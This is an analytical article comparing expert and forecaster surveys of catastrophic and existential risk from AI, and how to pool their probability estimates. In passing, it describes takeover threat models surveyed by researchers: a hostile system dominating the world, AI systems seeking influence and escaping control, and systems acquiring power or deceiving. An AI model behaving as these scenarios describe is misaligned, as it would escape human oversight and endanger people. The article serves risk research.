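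The ranking also depends on what precautions experts assume. When they assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce each risk, the estimated probability of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. For competitive dynamics it fell to 7%, below environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralisation (11%). A government that expects to take such measures would therefore rank the risks differently from one that expects to do nothing. However, the result for environmental harm comes from only 34 experts, and the survey left experts to imagine their own policies. The estimate for competitive dynamics may also have fallen further partly because it started higher.

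Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, says a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks. In the full paper, Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a convenient threshold for comparison, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move risks across it.

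They also warn against combining the 18 figures. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But a single disaster could count under several of the risks. In the extreme case, if the other risks caused catastrophes only when the most likely one did, the chance would be no higher than the largest figure, 21.5%. The experts did not estimate the combined probability, so the study gives no overall estimate of the risk from AI.

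### Concerns across the whole list

Experts rated severity only in their own areas, so each row of the table comes from a different group of people. Someone may have become a weapons specialist because they consider weapons especially dangerous, and this self-selection could be stronger in some fields than in others. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from the full list.

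The experts' choices were scattered. Only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, in their top three. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, deliberate disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share a basic picture of the facts, partly because AI shows each of them material that suits their existing beliefs. In a sample of this size, each share has a margin of error of five or six points, so the gap between first and fifth could be due to chance. All five shares are well above the 12.5% that random choices would produce, so experts do favour some risks over others.

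Overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people trusting or depending on AI when they should not, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind because they are prominent, or that the severity scale misses something experts care about. The written comments suggest another explanation: experts had different ideas of what a top concern is. One expert chose risks that were already doing damage and did not depend on future breakthroughs. Another chose loss of human agency because they expected other people to neglect it. A third left out probable harms that institutions were likely to fix, and picked overreliance because the erosion of human judgement would be slow, silent and very hard to reverse. These are all sensible ways to choose a priority, but only some depend on how large the risk is.

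### Agreement in the middle, disagreement about the worst cases

For most risks, the typical expert's average severity was close to "substantial". Experts differed most over how many of their 100 points to put on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that this disagreement was smaller for risks with a record of past harm, such as cybercrime, and larger for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare. Two of those four are in the top five by severity, and their averages combine some very different opinions.

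Experts gave low ratings to AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer harm. But the severity scale had no category for such harm, and experts interpreted the question in incompatible ways. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their charts and advise against reading the low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

In their comments on misalignment, experts disagreed about how AI will develop. One expected that by 2030 leading models would complete software tasks that would take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough to sustain sophisticated attacks on infrastructure, and thought catastrophe quite likely under business as usual. Some objected that AI systems have no goals of their own. Another expert predicted many narrow systems, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, and so gave less extreme answers than they would have for a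 single superintelligent system. More evidence about how AI systems behave could narrow these disagreements.

Other disagreements came from how experts interpreted the scale. One expert spread the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe over five years, or $20 billion a year, and argued that cyberattacks involving AI already did more damage than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. An expert who had deaths in mind could agree with both about the facts and still assign hardly any points to catastrophe.

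The organisers had already run into this problem in a pilot test. They originally set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some existing risks do more than $10 billion of damage every year. This left a gap in the scale, since severe losses ended at $10 billion. One participant asked where to put a loss between the two amounts.

Experts also had no common baseline. One asked whether to count all harm associated with AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The choice matters a lot for environmental damage and inequality, which were serious problems before modern AI, but hardly at all for misaligned AI, which could not exist without it.

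Experts agreed more about who should deal with the risks than about which risk is largest. They rated the responsibility and vulnerability of seven types of actor, from AI developers to members of the public. The researchers counted a consensus only when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median. For most risks, the panel reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility, and it gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable.

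### Categories that combine capabilities

The study mostly compared things other than AI capabilities. Competitive dynamics and governance failure describe how companies and governments behave. Power centralisation is an outcome that several capabilities could bring about, and false information is largely a failure of AI to work as intended.

The "dangerous capabilities" category includes deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread copies of itself). It therefore combines several positions from the debate about which capabilities matter most, including those focused on loss of control, automated research and help for attackers. An expert who fears engineered viruses and one who fears deceptive AI could each put 30 points on catastrophe in this category, and the results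 would show them as agreeing.

Saeri and colleagues classify a harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it needs a human who deliberately uses AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Participants may have divided the categories differently. One who named weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern justified it mainly with phishing and cloned voices, which fit better in the separate category for fraud and scams.

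How a survey divides risks into categories can also decide which one ranks first. This survey listed disinformation and loss of consensus reality separately, and 22.1% and 21.6% of experts named them. If it had merged them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have named the combined category, depending on how many chose both. That category would have ranked above the leading one, weapons and cyberattacks, unless at least 78% of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation. If the survey had instead split the leading category into cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, each could have ranked below power centralisation.

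The list also includes both causes and their effects, so experts who expect the same chain of events can name different steps in it, as with automated research and biology. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it directly causes other harms, such as racing and unsafe deployment, which the list also counts under competitive dynamics.

### An earlier survey of catastrophe scenarios

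*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the explanation, with a sixth option for anything else. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the questionnaire to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Assuming a catastrophe removes disagreement about the overall level of risk, so Experts X and Y in the earlier illustration, whose estimates differed a hundredfold, would give the same answers.

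In the first scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world. The next two follow Christiano's accounts. In one, many systems learn to seek influence and later escape control. In the other, systems pursue what is easy to measure at the expense of what people want. The remaining scenarios are a war that becomes catastrophic only because of advances in AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

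The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Many individual respondents did not rate the scenarios as about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and across the six options the interquartile range was between 15 and 31 percentage points. Of the respondents, 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, but this is weaker evidence of disagreement because 10% was close to the typical answer.

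The researchers also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). The high figure for "other" suggests that many of them thought the standard list left out something important, and most of the alternatives they described had never been described publicly. One of the survey's authors later acknowledged that the scenarios were not cleanly separate, and called the results only "signposts" to what people find plausible.

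The median respondent to the earlier survey gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Five years later, misalignment did not reach the top five by severity in the Delphi study. Part of the difference may be due to the threshold for harm, since the earlier survey covered only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, while the Delphi study also counts a cyberattack that costs $100 billion. But the earlier respondents also all came from a small community that had spent years thinking about misaligned AI, and they answered before chatbots were in wide use. Even then, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since they entered the field. The two surveys differ in too many ways to show how much of the change is due to the threshold.

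The 2020 questionnaire did not rank capabilities either. An engineered virus could be the weapon in the war scenario or the misuse scenario, and a hostile AI system might also use one.

### A threshold of 50 deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute used a far lower threshold in one question for Wave 9 of its expert panel, in May and June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians of 62% and 50% gives a probability of roughly 31% by 2035.

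Forecasters most often expected the cause to be either errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Transport accidents and deliberate human weaponisation of AI were in a lower tier. The institute's summary gives this order without percentages, so it doesn't show how large the gaps between the tiers are.

Accidents rank high here partly because a single failure in a power grid or hospital network could kill 50 people, though few such failures could kill a million. For any cause, the frequency of events above a threshold is the frequency of all its events multiplied by the share that exceed the threshold, and that share can differ enormously between causes.

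As an invented example, suppose an expert expects an AI-related accident to kill at least 50 people once every ten years, and expects one in 100,000 of those accidents to kill more than a million. The same expert expects a biological attack using AI to kill at least 50 people once a century, but expects one in 20 of those attacks to kill more than a million. Accidents are then ten times as frequent as attacks if the threshold is 50 deaths, but attacks are 500 times as frequent if it is a million, at one every 2,000 years against one accident every million years. The expert could therefore give opposite rankings in two surveys with different thresholds without changing any beliefs.

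The financial threshold complicates this comparison. The Delphi study and Wave 9 both count an event that causes $100 billion in losses, though their thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of 20,000. An expensive cyberattack that kills nobody could qualify in both, which may help explain why cyberattacks rank high in each. A biological attack that kills 1,000 people would probably qualify in Wave 9, but in the Delphi study only if it also caused losses that large.

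The two studies also divide attacks differently. The Delphi study puts cyberattacks and other weapons in one category, which leads its list of concerns. Wave 9 separates cyberattacks from deliberate weaponisation, and the two end up in different tiers. The Wave 9 forecasters were judging what is most likely to cause a much smaller disaster over a much longer period, so their ranking doesn't imply that they consider biological weapons a minor danger. To separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the categories, one panel would have to rank the same list of causes twice, once for events with 50 deaths and once for events with a million.

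## How widely estimates of the overall risk spread

Experts can rank the dangers in the same order and still disagree widely about the total risk. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the data and found that even the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

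### AI researchers in 2023

Those 1,321 answers come from a survey in which Grace and colleagues asked about such outcomes in four ways. They asked nearly every respondent to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. Respondents then divided 100% between five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of extremely bad. Each person also received one of three direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

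| Subject of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | Not reported |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| The same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| The same outcome from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

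The share of respondents who gave a chance of at least 10% varied with the wording, from 38% on the question about long-run effects to 51% on the one about control. The means are far above most of the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

The answers about control are too high to be consistent with the others. Extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the control question should get a lower probability than the general one. Respondents instead gave it a probability 3.2 points higher on average. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 edition of the survey shows the same pattern. People often find a specific story more believable than the broader event that contains it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Naming a mechanism may therefore raise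 the estimate by making the catastrophe easier to picture.

The question about long-run effects has the lowest mean of the four, even though its worst category includes extinction and respondents were told to assume that very powerful AI will exist. They had to divide 100% between five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one.

These effects are modest compared with some others. The same researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but when asked about machines able to take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two question formats. The graduates gave much lower figures when they saw example odds of other rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed,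 but the difference between a 5% and a 10% median still means little.

The spread among answers to the same wording is harder to dismiss. For the general question, the median was 5% and the interquartile range was 19 percentage points. The lower quartile was therefore between 0% and 5%, and the upper quartile was between 19% and 24%, at least 4.8 times the lower one. If the lower quartile was 1%, the upper quartile was 20%, or 20 times as high.

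Many researchers, optimists and pessimists alike, find both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes plausible but disagree about how likely each one is. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

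Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The top five, by the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme", were false information such as deepfakes (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control of populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). Most of these could do serious damage without coming close to causing extinction, and a researcher could rate all five as extreme concerns while still answering 0% to the extinction question.

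Respondents also answered questions more directly related to loss of control, judging how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% considered it likely or very likely that systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The median respondent put only one trait, taking actions to gain power, below an even chance, and opinion on it was divided. A person can therefore expect AI to surprise people without expecting it to compete with them for control.

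Since only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, their answers might not represent the field. Grace points out in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that the invitation offered payment and did not mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Grace also estimates that only about 15% of those who saw the questions answered none. This is good evidence that the 5% median did not result from worried researchers being more likely to take part. It is weaker evidence about the extremes, because a fairly small number of missing people at either end could change the range a good deal without moving the median.

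The 2023 answers are now three years old, and opinion about AI can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. But the mean answer to the general extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for extremely bad long-run effects fell from 14% to 9%. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and described the results as coming soon, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. The 2023 answers are best treated as a record of what researchers thought in the first year after ChatGPT.

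### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are even older: they closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The tournament's 80 experts came from several fields, but the expert medians that Hadshar reports for AI come from only about 30 AI specialists.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
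| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The gap between the groups' medians grows over time in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio. For the catastrophe question, the difference rises from about a third of a percentage point in 2030 to almost ten points in 2100, while the ratio falls from 35 to just under six. For extinction, the ratio falls from 200 to about eight. In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about whether AI could do such damage within eight years, which both thought very unlikely.

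The figures for 2100 also suggest that the groups disagreed more about whether an AI catastrophe would happen than about whether one would lead to near-extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median implies that experts expected about 25% of AI catastrophes to end in near-extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. These figures are rough, because the ratio of two medians need not match any individual's view, but the difference between them is small compared with the nearly sixfold difference over whether a catastrophe would happen at all. Teams that argued about whether AI could hunt down the last survivors would therefore have been addressing the smaller part of the disagreement.

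Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Engineered pathogens, which the organisers covered in a separate survey after the tournament, came below both, at 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. The ranking again depends on the threshold, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave many survivors.

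That later survey also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The median chance of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median thus went from nearly nine times the superforecasters' to six times, and then to a little over twice. Some of their disagreement seems to have been about when the danger would come. The comparison is imperfect because the conditional question counted extinction from any cause, while the original counted only extinction from AI.

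After four months of discussion, the superforecasters and experts had not changed each other's views much, according to Karger and colleagues. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on several tests, superforecasters more than experts. Underestimating test scores doesn't make a forecaster wrong about catastrophe, but anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress has a reason to revise it.

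### A panel that keeps answering

In June 2025, the institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their forecasts in writing.

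On many questions, panellists give a low, a middle and a high forecast, which lets the researchers separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance (the standard deviation squared) within each forecast is 25. The two central forecasts each lie 5 points from their average of 15%, so disagreement adds another 25. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance of 50.

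The results for the real panel were almost the same. Across all the questions that allowed the calculation, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. Experts disagreed very widely on some questions. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. But even if somebody could identify the expert with the best-founded view, 49% of the variance would typically remain, and the standard deviation would fall by only 30%.

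Those questions were about what AI will do and how widely people will use it, but the same arithmetic can be applied to extinction. For an event that either happens or does not, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's average probability, and the part due to disagreement is the variance of the individual answers. For the general wording in the 2023 survey, disagreement therefore accounts for 0.23² / (0.162 × 0.838), or 39%, of the total variance. In the two hypothetical Delphi panels described earlier, the share would be zero for the experts who were all equally unsure and 100% for those who were sure and contradicted one another. The AI researchers' answers covered the whole scale, but more of the variance came from their individual uncertainty than from the differences between them.

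In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the same threshold for catastrophe that the tournament had used, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time, it asked for separate estimates under different rates of AI progress up to 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

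| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the medians for experts. For 2050 and 2100, the estimated risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That ratio is nearly as large as the one between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament. The experts' 2026 median for 2100 is about the same as the superforecasters' 2022 median if progress is slow, and close to the AI experts' 2022 median if it is rapid. Some of the spread in overall estimates may therefore come from different expectations about progress. The institute's summary doesn't include quartiles for these forecasts, so it doesn't show how much the panellists disagreed within each scenario.

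Panellists also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some forecasters thought AI would become so involved in every possible cause of disaster that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others counted the non-AI causes as large, separate risks. These two groups might give the same probability of a nuclear war that AI helps to start, but very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

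### The 23% that was not a probability

Combining the slow and rapid estimates into one requires the probability of each scenario, which the panel's founding report does not provide. The report says that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030, but the experts had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress.

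*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, shows why an expert's probability of rapid progress can differ from their forecast of the panel's vote. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. Their best forecast of the vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The gap is larger in the other direction, since an expert with the same opinion of the panel who predicted a 23% vote would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

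The mistake affects the overall risk less. Suppose an expert accepts the Wave 9 medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, considers only the slow and rapid scenarios. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, their total is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%. With a 4% chance, it is 2.3%. That difference matters, but it is minor compared with the differences between individual researchers in the 2023 survey.

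The institute corrected the wording in the report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, but the correction cannot show what the experts meant by their answers. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if it asked for a plain probability. Others may have done the same, so the 23% probably combines answers to two different questions.

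The researchers chose this odd format so that the forecast could be scored. People may still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The researchers also replied that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18, and titotal accepts that. Titotal suggests asking for the plain probability as well, and using the prediction about the panel only for scoring. A reader of the post separately objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less than that had no lower scenario to choose.

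### When language models answer instead

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked many language models the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. The analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range and a short explanation, and chose the most likely cause from a list of four. Kauk ran every model five times at each level of reasoning it offered, at a total cost of about $35.

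The models nearly agreed, with a median estimate of 10% and the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers' 23. This slightly understates the models' spread, because each model's estimate is an average of five runs while each researcher answered only once. Judging by the variation Kauk found between runs, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. By the calculation used above, disagreement accounts for 39% of the variance among the researchers and about 2% among the models.

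Estimates from newer models varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released since. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so the higher estimates might be due to greater capability, but they might equally reflect differences in how developers train their more expensive models. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, though it raised the top of the range.

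The models' agreement is less impressive than agreement among 241 people who had thought about the question separately, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably includes the survey itself and articles about its results. In 18% of the explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the estimates are unlikely to be independent judgments and may be a kind of average of what people have written, adjusted by each developer's training. If so, another hundred models would add very little evidence. The 10% figure is also a poor summary of the researchers' answers, since it is twice their median and well below their mean.

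The models were just as uniform about the cause. They named loss of control in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%. They almost never chose malicious use, though most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought that dangerous groups using AI deserved serious concern. The format exaggerates the models' agreement because each model had to pick a single cause. A model that rated loss of control only slightly more likely than misuse would give the same answer as one that ruled out misuse. The safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 could spread their probabilities over several scenarios, and their median estimates for those scenarios were nearly equal.

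Using language models in place of human respondents, as researchers already do in some surveys, would save money but would probably understate the disagreement on this question. An official who asked 20 of these models would probably get answers fairly close to 10%, while a random sample of 20 of the AI researchers would include, on average, at least one who answered 0% and at least one who answered 70% or more.

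## Why the average depends on a few high estimates

People usually combine very different estimates from AI researchers by averaging them. For the general extinction question in the 2023 survey, the average was 16.2%, but the median was 5%, so at least half of the researchers gave an answer less than a third of the average.

Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the average of 16.2%. The more worried half contributed at least 13.7 points, or 85% of the average. According to Kauk's figures, about 66 of the 1,321 researchers answered 70% or more, and they account for at least 3.5 points. If those 66 had all answered 10%, the average would have fallen by at least three points and the median would still have been 5%.

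Answers like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very high values account for much of the average. This is more likely when the probabilities are small, because an estimate can be at most 5 points below 5% but up to 95 points above it. The language models' estimates were an exception, with a mean of 10.2% that was almost the same as their median.

Another question in the 2023 survey shows how much a few extreme answers can raise a mean. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000. Some respondents had written "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Three such answers among roughly 390 would be enough to produce that mean. Estimates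 of the probability of extinction can't exceed 100%, so no single researcher could raise their mean by more than 0.08 percentage points, and the high estimates that raise it come from dozens of people.

### Reading very small probabilities

The 2022 forecasting tournament shows the low estimates more clearly, because many participants gave answers far below 1%. 163 experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven of them, including six superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the median was about 1%. The 95th percentile was 37%, roughly 390,000 times the 5th percentile of about one in a million. For extinction through nuclear war, the ratio between those percentiles was under 6,000.

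On an ordinary linear chart, the lower half of the superforecasters' answers looks like a single clump at the bottom of the axis, even though some of them differ by a factor of millions. A logarithmic scale spaces answers by their ratio, so the step from 0.001% to 0.01% takes up as much room as the step from 1% to 10%.

A logarithmic scale puts 99% and 99.9% at almost the same point, though the chance of survival is ten times as high at 99%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, avoid this by treating both ends of the scale alike. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 99% corresponds to odds of 99 and 99.9% to odds of 999.

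The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison within one group, as it did for the gap between experts and superforecasters. Most of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 somewhere between one in a thousand and near certainty. That range spans about three factors of ten, while their answers for 2030 spanned about ten. Measured in percentage points, they would seem to disagree less about 2030 than about 2100, because nearly all the 2030 answers are tiny.

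The small answers that matter so much on a logarithmic scale are also the least reliable, because people tend to answer in whole numbers. Rounding 23% to 25% hardly changes anything, but rounding 0.01% up to 1% overstates the risk a hundredfold. Small answers were especially awkward to give in the 2023 survey's question about long-run effects, where a researcher who wanted to enter one in a million would have had to type 0.0001 and adjust the other four figures to fit.

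Grace would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but doubts that the 5% answers did, because someone rounding a tiny number would write 0 or 1. The experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed almost a millionfold depending on the question's wording is less reassuring, because nobody knows which estimates were closer to what they believed.

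### Three ways to pool the answers

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle answer. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* experts and converts the result back to a probability:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*)

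Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the log-odds. Adamczewski uses two pairs of forecasts to show how this differs from the ordinary mean. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so lowering one forecast tenfold barely changes the mean. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

The case for the mean is strongest when one expert is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is 5.5%, and anyone calculating expected deaths should use that number. Also, if two dangers can't both occur, the mean estimate for "either one" equals the sum of their separate means. The other two rules don't guarantee this, which makes it harder to divide a total risk between capabilities.

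Mistakes in the highest and lowest answers have little effect on the median. It stays the same whether the most worried expert says 50% or 90%, and whether an answer of zero means one in a thousand or one in a billion. But the median can be unstable when opinion splits into two camps. Adamczewski found such a split in estimates of the chance that all occupations would be automated by 2080 and by 2100, with many answers near 0%, many near 100% and fewer in between. With answers divided this way, a few people changing sides could move the median most of the way across the scale.

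Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point out that a very low estimate may reflect real knowledge, such as a technical obstacle that other experts have missed. The rule also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after the experts all update on the same evidence. If new evidence multiplies the odds fivefold for both the 1% expert and the 10% expert, the geometric mean gives 14.3% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 22.5% if the analyst pools first and 20.3% if the experts update first.

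On 847 questions with known outcomes at the forecasting site Metaculus, pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of odds gave an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. These differences are small, and the forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%, so the results are poor evidence about how to pool answers of one in a million.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Analysts can leave zeros out, as in the tournament percentiles above, but that removes the least worried people. They can also replace each zero with a small number, but the choice of number is arbitrary. Compared with leaving them out, counting the tournament's seven zeros as one in a million would lower the pooled risk of AI extinction by about 30%, and counting them as one in a quadrillion would lower it by about 70%. The arithmetic mean would fall by only 4% in either case.

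Adamczewski thinks winsorizing, or capping extreme answers, is too subjective for a headline result. For the survey's question about when machines will outperform people, the ordinary mean roughly matched the geometric mean you would get by raising every answer below about 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%. Those limits would be far too crude for the question about extinction, because at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less.

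None of the three rules accounts for how the experts reached their numbers. If two experts both start at 1% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, each will report about 9%. All three rules then give 9%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would say 50%. If the two experts had instead read the same paper, 9% would be right.

### The same answers, two different rankings

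The choice of rule affects the ranking most when experts disagree much more about one danger than another. In this invented example, five experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI autonomy at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 50%. They put the chance of one from AI's biological capabilities at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 3%.

| Pooling rule | Autonomy | Biology | Autonomy's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
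| Mean | 10.1% | 1.5% | 87% |
| Median | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.35% | 1.25% | 22% |

A funder who divided a budget in proportion to risk would give autonomy 87%, 9% or 22% of the money, depending on the rule used to pool the experts' answers. The ranking changes only because of that rule, since every row uses the same answers.

Autonomy leads by the mean only because of the fifth expert's estimate, and would lose that lead if the estimate were below about 6.8%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to the first expert's estimate. If that expert had answered 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, which could happen just by rounding differently, the mean would still be 10.1%, but autonomy's share by the geometric mean would fall from 22% to 10%.

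Real answers don't always fit this pattern. The next table pools the tournament's nonzero forecasts of extinction by 2100, converted to annual risk.

| Pooling rule | AI, per year | Nuclear war, per year | AI's risk as a multiple of nuclear war's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 0.021% | 5.8 |
| Median | 0.013% | 0.0013% | 10 |
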